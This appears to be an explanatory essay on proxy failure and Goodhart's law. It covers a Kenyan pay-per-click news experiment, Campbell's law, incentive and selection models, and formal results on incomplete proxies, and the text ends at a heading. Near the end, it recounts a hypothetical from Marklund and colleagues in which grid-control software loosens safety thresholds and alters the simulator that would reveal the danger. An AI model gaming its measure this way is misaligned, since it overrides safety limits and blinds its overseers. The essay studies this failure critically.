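# Economies that optimize a single measure, and what happens when AI beats people at it

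## What is a proxy, and what does it mean for an economy to run on one?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an underlying goal that is hard to measure. Editors who want informed readers count clicks. Universities that want sound research count papers and citations, and governments that want their citizens to live well track gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces. Social scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about what happens when people try hard to raise a proxy and the goal does not improve with it. AI adds something new to that argument, because AI systems can now produce articles, papers and much other paid work, and may raise these numbers more cheaply than people can.

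The difference between a proxy and a goal is easiest to see on a small scale, as in how one Kenyan news site paid its writers. The site opened in 2014 to supply good local news and draw readers into civic life, and it made its money from advertising. It paid freelance writers 100 Kenyan shillings, a little under a dollar, for each published article. Starting in September 2017, the site kept 72 randomly chosen writers on that fee and paid 74 others by the click for five months, as Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues report in *Incentivizing Engagement* (2025). Under the new contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing, and an article needed about 800 views to match the old fee.

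The change worked as judged by clicks. Views per article tripled, and the click-paid writers drew 107% more views per day than the flat-fee writers despite publishing 74% fewer articles. The site's profits rose because it was also paying these writers less in total. The share of their work on politics rose by 33 percentage points while the share on local reporting fell by 19 points, and their articles became 58% more negative.

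None of this required cheating. The site counted each internet address only once a day, so nobody could raise the count much by refreshing a page. The writers did what the contract paid for, but the site had set out to supply local news, and these writers were now producing less of it.

The experiment doesn't show whether readers were worse off. More people read the articles, which has some value, and the five months included the rerun of a presidential election that Kenya's Supreme Court had annulled, so readers had good reason to want political news. Balbuzanov and colleagues also found that risk-averse writers cut their output a lot while writers who liked risk barely changed theirs, which suggests that output fell steeply partly because the contract's risk put writers off, and not only because they were chasing clicks.

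In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) describe such arrangements in general terms. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Here the site was the regulator and the writers were the agents. Proxy failure occurs when further gains on the proxy stop serving the goal, or damage it. John and colleagues stress that the failure is often only partial.

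Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, pictures the partial relation between a proxy and its goal as an angle between two axes. At 0° the axes coincide, and any work that raises the proxy serves the goal equally well. At 90°, work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and past 90° it does harm. The cosine of the angle, which runs from 1 down to −1, expresses how informative the proxy remains about the goal once everybody is chasing it. Braganza presumes that most real proxies fall somewhere between 0° and 90°, where even single-minded chasing does some good. Nobody has a way to measure the angle between, for example, clicks and informed readers.

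### Attention, citations and GDP

Advertisers and social media companies measure attention through engagement, which includes recorded actions such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Advertisers use these counts to decide where to spend, and social media companies use them to decide which posts and videos to show. In a newsroom, the same click can mean different things to editors and writers. Nieman Lab's *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014), which presents Angèle Christin's fieldwork at French and American websites, reports that editors kept traffic targets in mind because their publications' survival depended on them, while writers took clicks as a sign of popularity. Clicks do not measure whether an article is true or whether the reader learned anything from it.

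In science, universities and funders use counts of papers and citations to decide who gets a post or a grant. They also look at where a paper appeared, often using the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive. The counts don't measure whether a finding holds up, so a paper still adds to a scientist's CV even if nobody can reproduce its result. Braganza notes that reproducibility plays only a minor role in the competition between scientists.

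Governments set economic policy with GDP growth in mind. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed an expert group to find indicators that could complement GDP, and the group published its findings in the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026). The group writes that people have come to treat GDP growth as "the closest thing the world has to a measure of progress", although growth has often come with lasting inequality, environmental damage and falling trust in public institutions (quoted in Lokmat Times, *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP*). It proposes keeping GDP and adding a dashboard of 31 other indicators.

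GDP differs from the other proxies here because it doesn't determine whether a firm survives. A writer can be paid by the click and a scientist can be hired for a publication list, but a firm closes when it loses money, whatever happens to GDP. John and colleagues accordingly list both profit and GDP as proxies for prosperity, with companies as the agents and the market as the regulator. Firms are therefore guided mostly by profit, while governments use GDP to judge the result.

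### Two laws from the 1970s

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do it. Many chose a measure of the money supply as an intermediate target, usually the one that had tracked national income most steadily. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, saw these relationships break down. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The paper dates from a July 1975 conference in Sydney and, according to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, was the first to mention what became Goodhart's law: a regularity that people have noticed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once they try to use it to control something.

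The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships anyway. But Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme in whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. He adds that the people who set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. He calls the law itself a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

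Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programs, came to a similar view in the same decade from different evidence. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the pupils the answers.

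Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Officials took elaborate precautions over the votes and very few over the census, yet people trusted only the census. He thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on the votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until recently. He therefore blamed the corruption more on how a number is used than on how officials collect it. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

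Under Goodhart's law, the people who read the number stop learning anything from it, and under Campbell's, the work itself also gets worse. A central bank that loses a good indicator can look for another, but pupils who spent their lessons memorizing the answers to one test don't get those lessons back.

The wording that most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. She was restating a version by Keith Hoskin. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's or Campbell's, and it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart said that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, and Campbell thought that some official figures, including the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune.

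### Why use proxies at all?

Despite these problems, a large society can't give up proxies. A patient in a village may know which doctor is good, but a funder with a thousand applications from strangers can't repeat their experiments, and an advertiser can't sit beside each reader. They need a way to compare results they will never inspect, and it has to be practical to apply to everybody.

Braganza argues more generally that any competition meant to serve an abstract goal has to rank the competitors, and that whatever produces the ranking is a proxy. A panel of experts is also a proxy if its verdict decides who wins, so replacing numbers with human judgment changes the competitors' target but doesn't remove the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise assume that large-scale policies have to rest on metrics, and ask when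 this is safe.

Judgment without numbers also has faults, most obviously favoritism. Despite his pessimistic law, Campbell wanted more measurement in government and thought poorly of the partisan judgment that administrators used without it.

### When a whole field depends on one number

The Kenyan experiment covered one news site with an unusual contract, not a whole economy. Even there, when a third group of 71 writers could choose how they were paid, only about 31% chose pay by the click. The rest kept the flat fee and could decide for themselves how much to think about traffic.

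A whole economy runs on a proxy when money, jobs and survival across a field all depend on the same number, so no member can ignore it alone. An editor may think clicks are a silly way to judge journalism, but advertisers still pay for them, and a rival who chases them will have more money to hire reporters. The Tow Center's *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics* describes American newsrooms in roughly this position. Gawker, a gossip site that embraced traffic figures early, and The New York Times were becoming more alike. Journalists at both hesitated to equate the size of an article's audience with its quality, but "no commercial media organization is exempt from playing the traffic game".

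Reach, the UK's largest commercial news publisher, gave reporters page-view targets and urged them to file several stories a day. In the first half of 2026, its visits from Google fell by 55% and its website audience by 40%, as Tobitt reports in *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge* (2026). Digital revenue fell by 11%. The share price dropped by nearly a quarter after the results came out, and managers told staff to expect more job cuts. Page views did not directly measure what was happening to the journalism in the meantime. In *The hollowing out of local newspapers*, Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) found that the company's restructuring of local papers into regional hubs had allowed the same content to spread across titles.

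Reach now plans to publish less and concentrate on original work. So a company can stop relying on a measure, or at least begin to. But Reach changed course only after the traffic had gone, and it now has a new target of 75,000 online subscribers by the end of 2026. Subscriber numbers may well be a better proxy, since people rarely keep paying for something they regret reading.

Braganza uses the term "proxy-economy" for a system that devotes a large part of its activity and resources to the proxy without furthering the goal. This is worse than dependence, since a field can depend completely on a number without becoming a proxy-economy. If the number is good enough, depending on it is just how strangers work together.

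### Four separate claims

The worry that AI will make all this worse combines four claims. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

1. Measures capture institutions. The people who run an organization start out using the number as a guide and end up serving it. They may come to care about it for its own sake, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, or the organizations that ignore it may simply go under. Showing this takes evidence on how a field's conduct changed once the number began to matter.
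2. AI can win on the measures. This calls for direct comparisons of AI and human work in front of the same readers, reviewers or customers, with the costs included.
3. Winning can leave people worse off. Here the evidence has to come from outside the proxy, because rising clicks cannot reveal whether readers are better informed.
4. The loss may be hard to reverse. In the scenario of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces them, and with it the means to change course. Most of the support for this claim has to come from models and historical comparison, since the scenario lies largely in the future.

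Suppose an AI system had won every click in Kenya by covering county government better than any freelancer could afford to. It would have beaten people on the measure, and readers would have gained. If it had won with lurid rubbish instead, and the site had noticed and gone back to paying human writers a flat fee, readers would have lost something, but only for a while. The 2017 experiment involved no AI, and the managers who set the contract could cancel it. The experiment bears mainly on the third claim, and even there it measured what the writers produced but not what readers got from it.

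Reversal is harder when no one person controls the contract. Braganza describes a lock-in where members of a field widely acknowledge that its measure has become a poor one, but say that competition leaves them little room to act on this. A scientist who decides to publish half as many papers and take twice as much care over each still has to compete for jobs with people who didn't cut back.

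## How does a single measure take over a whole field of organizations?

A scientist may publish too many thin papers because of incentives, a change in what people value, or selection. The university may pay for the papers. The scientist may have come to think that a long list of papers is good research. Or the scientist may never have changed, and still has a job because slower colleagues lost theirs. All three can affect a whole field at once. It matters which is at work, because an employer can quickly scrap a bad bonus scheme but can't do much about who got hired over the past twenty years.

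### Incentives

The standard economic account comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their model an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. The employer sets a fixed wage plus a bonus on the measured results. The employee then decides how much effort to put into each task. With one measured task and one that nobody can measure, the best bonus b is

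b = (V₁ − s·V₂) / (1 + r·σ²·k)

V₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and V₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The factor s is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. So the top line is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of what it displaces. The bottom line is about risk: r is how much the employee dislikes uncertain pay, σ² is how much luck affects the measurement, and k is how steeply the bonus has to rise to draw out more effort. (In the original notation s is C₁₂/C₂₂ and k is C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, where C is the employee's private cost of effort and the subscripts mark its second derivatives.)

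Even when a measure is perfectly accurate, it can be best to attach only a small bonus to it, or none, if pursuing it pulls people away from something valuable.

Suppose a reporter has ten hours to divide between writing stories, which the editor counts, and checking them, which nobody counts. The value to the paper is the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of checking, because neither is worth anything without the other. On a flat wage, the reporter prefers to split the time evenly. For each further hour the reporter moves from checking to writing, the paper has to raise the hourly bonus for writing by another $10.

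| Bonus per hour of writing | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $10 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| $50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the hours of writing double and the paper's value falls to zero. Moving the first hour from checking to writing lowers the value by one point, while moving the last two lowers it by sixteen. Like the table, the equation implies that the best bonus is zero, because V₁ and V₂ are equal at an even split and each hour of writing displaces exactly one hour of checking.

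Bonuses can still be worth paying. If the $10 also led the reporter to spend two extra hours writing, the paper would get eight hours of writing and four of checking, which is worth 32 before the cost of the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also describe a case in which the employee doesn't care how the hours are divided between tasks and the employer needs some of both. Any bonus, however small, then leads the employee to spend every hour on the measured task, so the best contract is a flat wage.

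Economists had long wondered why so many companies pay flat wages when they could pay for performance. John and colleagues attribute this to the risk of proxy failure, which is probably only part of the reason. Flat wages also protect employees from bad luck, and the Kenyan writers who turned down pay by the click may have wanted that protection more than the freedom to report on county government. But some bonus schemes have gone wrong in the way the model predicts. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key repeatedly. A large bank rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction, and some of the rewards soon went to managers of its least profitable branches.

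All of these employers could have cut the bonus, but an editor can't cut what advertisers pay per view, and no advertiser set out to design a contract for journalism.

### When the number becomes the goal

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employee always knows what the job is for. The reporter on the $50 bonus still knows that checking is important, and would presumably go back to it if the bonus ended. Other researchers doubt that people separate the measure from the purpose of the job so easily.

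Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers lose sight of a goal and act as though its measure were the goal. A company wants loyal customers, so it runs a satisfaction survey, and after a while its managers mean the survey score when they talk about loyalty. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied this in experiments that put participants in the role of managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found more surrogation when pay depended on a single measure of a company's strategy than when it depended on several. In a 2013 paper, they found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

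The pay result suggests that incentives and values are hard to separate, because a bonus can also change what people think they are working for. Short experiments with invented companies can't show how long this change lasts or how much damage it does in a real firm.

Real cases are harder to interpret. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to sell more products to each customer opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. John and colleagues attribute this to excessive incentives, which seems right for the staff, because somebody who opens a fake account knows that it isn't a customer relationship. Executives who took the rising number of accounts as proof of good relationships may have been surrogating, but that is difficult to tell from outside.

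People are likely to drift from the goal toward the measure. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) points out that the option that serves the goal usually has a payoff that is vaguer, comes later and matters less to the person choosing. People discount rewards for all three reasons. A proxy is an attempt to make the goal concrete and immediate, so it has the advantage almost by definition. For example, a journal's impact factor triggers a rapid reward signal in neuroscientists' brains.

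Conscience may help less than one would hope. Braganza imagines a scientist weighing a questionable research practice against the jobs of the people in the lab. If the grant falls through, colleagues will certainly lose their jobs, whereas the harm the practice does to science is uncertain and spread over strangers. Many people would consider the questionable practice the more ethical choice.

Nguyen's term "value capture" covers more than surrogation. It happens when a person or group with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and that version takes over their reasoning about what to do. For example, someone joins a social network to talk to friends and ends up caring about likes. Someone else buys a fitness tracker for their health and walks in circles at bedtime to complete the day's steps.

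The walker may know that steps and health are different things and want the steps anyway. Nguyen also thinks that value capture does harm even when the metric is decent, because an institution designs a metric to work for everybody, so it can't fit what any particular person or school cares about. Nguyen seems to undervalue the benefits. A step counter gets some people walking who would otherwise have sat down, and a common measure can help an applicant with no connections. Nguyen grants that simple values are clearer and easier to share, but holds that in exchange people stop working out for themselves what matters to them.

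Nguyen discusses a case studied by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who interviewed people at American law schools about the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Before the rankings, one school could concentrate on public-interest law and another on serving its region, and applicants had to work out which kind of school they wanted. The magazine put all the schools on one list. Schools then moved scholarship money away from applicants who needed it and toward those with high test scores, which counted in the ranking. Many administrators resented the rankings but followed them anyway, so their own values can't have been the whole explanation. A school that fell in the rankings risked losing students and donors, regardless of what its dean believed.

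### Selection

Selection can work even when nobody is offered a bonus and nobody's values change. A hundred laboratories might each use the methods their heads learned as students, and some of those methods might happen to produce more papers. The laboratories using them would win more grants and train more students, who would take the methods with them when they set up their own laboratories. After a few generations, most of the field would work this way, although nobody had lowered their standards. Companies' practices can spread similarly, through spin-offs and imitators.

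In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated such a process and found that the least rigorous methods took over under most plausible conditions, even though no simulated researcher responded to incentives. But the simulation also didn't include any desire to do good science, and the two acknowledged that they might have left out something that counteracts the trend. Braganza built a model to test what happens when competitors do care about the goal.

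### Braganza's model, step by step

The model has 100 agents, who could be scientists, journalists or firms. Each has a talent, a level of effort and a practice, which is a way of working that others can learn. A practice is an angle between the two axes Braganza uses to represent a proxy and its goal, measured from the proxy axis. In the main runs the axes are 45° apart, so a practice at 0° aims purely at the proxy and one at 45° purely at the goal. An agent with effort e and angle θ adds e·cos θ to the proxy and e·cos(45° − θ) to the goal.

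With ten units of effort, an agent who pursues only the score earns a score of 10 and contributes about 7 to the goal, while an agent who pursues only the goal contributes 10 and scores about 7. To match the first agent's score, the second needs about 41% more effort, which doubles the cost because the cost of effort rises with its square.

Each round starts with a decision about effort. The agents take turns, in random order, to look at how everyone is scoring and try out a few changes to their own effort. They keep whichever one gives them the highest value of

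U = g·(contribution to the goal) + P(own score − threshold) − e²/t

The threshold separates winners from losers, and its height depends on the intensity of competition. When Braganza sets competition to 0.9, only the top 10% of scorers are winners. P converts the distance from the threshold into a feeling of gain or loss, with losses weighing 2.25 times as much as gains. Talent, t, makes effort easier, and g is how much the agents care about the goal for its own sake. In the main version, agents choose only how hard to work and keep the practice they started with.

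Selection then removes some of the losers. In the runs described here, each loser faces a 10% risk per round of leaving the profession permanently. A newcomer fills each vacancy and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a random error of around 2°. Talent isn't passed on, so the newcomer draws a new value. Competition can therefore keep talented people in the field, but only practices build up from one generation to the next.

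Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with g at zero, so that no agent cared about the goal. Competition made agents work harder and favored the talented, and both the proxy and the goal did best when about 60% of agents were losers. Beyond that point, more and more agents gave up trying. Meanwhile, the average practice, which had started halfway between the axes, moved toward the proxy, and did so faster when competition was stronger. Some highly talented agents lost even though they contributed more to the goal than many of the winners.

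When the axes were at 90°, so that work aimed purely at the proxy did nothing for the goal, scores were still highest when about 60% of competitors lost. Performance on the goal was best with far less competition, so anyone who judged the field by its scores would have recommended too much competition.

Braganza then gave the agents a moderate concern for the goal and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. Practices still moved toward the proxy but stopped short of it. Stronger competition made them reach that point sooner but hardly changed where it was. Without the agents' concern for the goal, selection would have continued until practices were fully proxy-oriented.

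Goal-minded agents win partly because their rivals get bored with pointless work, not because they are better at the contest. An agent whose practice has drifted very close to the proxy can score easily, but it knows that the work achieves little and gets less satisfaction from it. On average, it therefore doesn't try hard enough to stay above the threshold.

The result held in more than 100 further runs with other settings, and under changes to how agents feel about winning and how selection works. When Braganza let the agents choose their practice as well as their effort, they settled about twice as far from the pure proxy. Where practices ended up depended mainly on how good the proxy was and how much the agents cared.

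How reassuring this is depends on g, which Braganza fixed in advance. All the agents care about the goal equally, and they care just as much after thousands of rounds. But surrogation and value capture are claims that years of working for a number change what people want. Because no agent cares more than the others, the model also can't show whether competition drives out the people who care most. It assumes that agents know what their work contributes to the goal, but a reporter who never meets a reader may not know this. The brake also depends on people's motives, so it may not carry over to AI systems. Braganza warns that they may lack the moral constraints and the intuitive grasp of the goal that the model's agents have.

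Even where the brake works, the field ends up in the lock-in that Braganza describes. Princeton University ran into something like this when it tried to stop grade inflation on its own. John and colleagues recount that no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. The people best placed to change a measure may also have little wish to. Successful scientists, for example, largely decide what counts as good science, and they succeeded under the existing measures.

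A field can be locked in to a measure without being a proxy-economy. If the proxy and goal axes are 45° apart, about 70% of the field's effort would still become progress on the goal, even if every organization pursued only the score. Most people would accept that. The term fits better near 90°, where little of the effort would serve the goal. Braganza notes that this waste would stay hidden as long as people kept judging the field by the same proxy.

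### Why the failure is often only partial

In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries soared. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to all residents. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some people had started breeding rats for the money.

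John and colleagues use the story to introduce a general account of proxy failure. They expect pressure that pushes a proxy and its goal apart wherever two conditions hold. First, the measure must have consequences for the people or organizations it ranks, as the bounty did. Second, it must be possible to raise the measure in ways that are at least partly separate from the goal, such as cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go. They also expect more of these loopholes in more complex systems, though they note that nobody has tested this rigorously. Proxy failure doesn't require cheating, because loopholes can emerge through trial and error and selection.

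The account predicts only a pressure toward collapse. The conditions are so common that it would be hard to believe if it predicted collapse every time. Several things can hold the pressure back. A scheme may fail so badly that somebody ends it, as the officials in Hanoi did (the breeders then released their now-worthless rats, and the rat population surged). A measure can also inflate and remain useful. If every student's grade goes up but the best students still get the best grades, an employer can still rank them. And some measures are hard to improve without doing the thing itself, as with a 100-meter time, which a sprinter can do little to improve except run faster.

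Many measures were also poor to begin with. In a reply to commentators on their paper, John and colleagues distinguish this from failure caused by chasing the measure. Clicks would fail to measure accuracy even if no editor had ever looked at them. But when writers learn which headlines draw clicks from people who then regret reading, clicks also become a worse guide to what readers want. Relying more on a measure that is merely incomplete may still do more good, while relying more on one that gets worse with use will tend to do more harm.

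### Markets as a constraint

Competition between companies is the best reason to think the problem is limited. Suppose a firm that wants profit judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. The staff respond by keeping calls short, and sales fall. The head of the department then has a strong reason to change the target. If nobody changes it and the losses are large enough, the firm goes bankrupt and its bad measure disappears too. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which a measure at the top, here profit, limits how far the measures below it can go astray.

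They contrast this with the story of a Soviet factory that was given a target for the number of nails and made millions of flimsy, useless ones. When the planners switched to a target for weight, the factory made a single enormous nail. The story is apocryphal, but the point about markets is sound, because a company that needs paying customers can't survive by making useless nails. Braganza is not complacent about markets but accepts a version of this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Profit combines what customers will pay with what a product costs to make, and a planning committee would struggle to gather as much information.

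The survival of a business practice doesn't show that it is the best one available, though economists have sometimes treated it as evidence of that. Bankruptcy takes time, so a company that looks successful today may not have suffered from its bad measures yet.

A more serious limit is that the market tests a company's internal measures against profit, which is itself a proxy. A firm can profit by selling something addictive, or by polluting a river and leaving the people downstream to bear the harm. Pollution taxes can bring profit closer to welfare, but someone outside the market has to impose them. Braganza argues that a whole system, such as a market economy or academic science, is not part of a larger competition that would eliminate it for using a bad measure.

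This is probably too strong. Countries compete for scientists and investment, and governments that let living standards slip can lose elections, though these checks are much slower and looser than bankruptcy. In the news business, the market's check is fairly quick, but it tests for sales rather than accuracy. Advertisers lose money when they pay for worthless clicks, so they have a strong reason to look for a measure that tracks sales better. But a reader who buys the advertised shoes is worth just as much to them if the article next to the advertisement was wrong.

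## When does pushing a measure harder make things worse?

A news site that depends on advertising earns nothing extra for being accurate, but its editors could work on sales without making it less accurate. Accuracy is at risk when it takes up something that could raise sales instead, such as reporters' time.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person gives a robot an incomplete description of what they want, but the mathematics applies just as well to a newsroom or a government.

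### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

The model describes the world with n numerical features. For a news site, these might be sales, accuracy, variety and local coverage. True utility, which represents the underlying goal, increases with every feature. The proxy depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those. Every feature uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. An optimizer changes the features, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

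If this process settles, every omitted feature will end up at its lower bound. Suppose the site has reached the highest possible sales and still has some accuracy left. The editors could cut accuracy slightly and use the reporters' freed time for stories that sell. Sales would then rise, so they can't have been at their highest. The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature until it can't fall any further, even if nobody wants it to fall.

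The proof requires every feature to use up resources. If inaccurate stories drove readers away, cutting accuracy would lower sales and the editors would stop. The model excludes this case because accuracy would be helping to produce sales. The theorem therefore fits best where a field can raise its measure without the thing the measure omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. It has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four values, and the squares of those values can add up to at most 100. The designers maximize the first two features because the others are harder to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two features they maximize. If no feature can go below zero, the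 optimizer ends with about 7.1 of each measured feature and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, whereas five of each feature would have given 20.

### A smaller example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses an example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

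Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units in the budget. One route from there to the highest possible x looks like this:

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step raises x without lowering y because it uses the spare part of the budget. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each further gain in x takes more y. In the last step, y falls by one unit and x rises by only 0.08. Anyone watching only x would see progress at every step and miss the loss in y.

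If the world starts with 2 of each instead, the optimizer ends in the same place, again destroying all of y, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. It rises only because it started so low. In both cases, splitting the budget evenly would have given 3.32 of each and a true utility of 6.64.

Neth's paper keeps the budget at 20, but we can extend the example by letting it grow to 200 while the optimizer keeps maximizing x. Then x reaches about 7.6 and y is still zero. True utility is now higher than anything the old budget could buy, so people who compare their lives with the past will think the measure has served them well. The growth hides the fact that an even split of the larger budget would have given them a true utility of 13.3.

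This only works because more x can make up for having no y. If true utility is x·y, maximizing x alone reduces utility to zero at any budget, while an even split gives about 11 with a budget of 20 and 44 with a budget of 200. The reporter's stories followed the same pattern, since they were worthless without checking. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the measured features can substitute for the omitted ones, which can't be determined from the proxy.

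### When is the loss certain?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee harm, and Neth calls the one they found Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that are within the budget and at least that good form a compact set when the lower bounds are ignored. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings true utility below the chosen level. Compactness typically holds when each feature adds less value per unit of budget as it increases.

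If Compactness holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that the guarantee fails for some proxy if Compactness doesn't hold.

They found that the early stages of optimization can be safe. If the proxy covers the features where resources currently do the most good, and the optimizer wastes nothing, then small increases in the proxy also increase true utility. So a successful trial of a new measure is weak evidence of what will happen after ten years of optimizing it.

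Neth objects that the guarantee relies too much on its proviso, because things may not be able to get bad enough for it to apply. The two-feature example satisfies Compactness, but the world that started with 2 of each ended up better off because y couldn't fall below zero. If y could have fallen to −10, true utility would have ended at about −5.7.

Compactness is also too strict. It can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, and proxy failure can surely happen even with such a limit. Neth squeezes true utility onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Maximizing x does the same kind of damage as before, but Compactness no longer holds. This seems a decisive objection to treating Compactness as the explanation of proxy failure, since the damage didn't depend on the scale.

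Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every affordable state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. When it holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best affordable state. This is a modest requirement, but it can fail. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The best plan is to spend everything on y, which leaves x at its lower bound, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility.

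Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the current one. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each satisfies this condition because no feasible state without y is worth more than 4.25, but the world that starts with 2 of each does not.

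Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. That is probably true in some places and not in others. For example, trying to attract more readers might improve a newspaper that nobody reads but damage one that is already good.

### Two ways to measure the loss

The two conditions correspond to two measures of what a proxy costs. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best affordable state and the state that maximizes the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the present and the state that maximizes the proxy, so a negative figure means that people have gained. In the example with true utility x + y, the losses are as follows (the last row is again the extension to a larger budget):

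| Start | Budget | Utility at start | Utility after maximizing x | Best possible | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 20 | 6.00 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 2 of each | 20 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| 3 of each | 200 | 6.00 | 7.64 | 13.29 | 5.65 | −1.64 |

Ideal proxy loss is also the most it would be worth giving up to learn what true utility is and maximize that instead. In the table, growth more than doubles the ideal proxy loss, even though it turns the actual loss into a gain. A society can therefore have more reason to improve its measurement as it gets richer, while becoming less likely to notice a problem.

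All of these results concern the long run, so they don't show whether the damage takes a month or a century. Neth acknowledges that a more informative answer would need assumptions about how the optimizer moves. The main model also leaves out uncertainty, strategic behavior by people who know they are being measured, and changes with other causes, such as a natural disaster. These gaps matter in practice. Neth doubts, for example, that people can reliably stop in time when they can't measure the goal.

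Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, do include uncertainty. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that carries limited information about what the designer wants. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and picks the course of action that scores highest on the proxy. The paper compares the result with what happens when a course of action is picked in complete ignorance. That outcome is useless but mostly harmless, as when a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there.

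They show that for the agent to stay above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p of information. D grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome, and p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome. If p is one in a million, the designer needs something like a million contingency plans. Without that much information, the agent does worse than one that knew nothing. Marklund and colleagues imagine software that runs an electricity grid and has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

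But under moderate optimization pressure, where the search for ways to raise the measure is less thorough, even a proxy with very little information can give better results than no information at all. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that this helps little because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones usually are too. Their relaxed version still rules out learning about one group from another, so their estimate of how much information a designer needs is probably much too high for ordinary cases.

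### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

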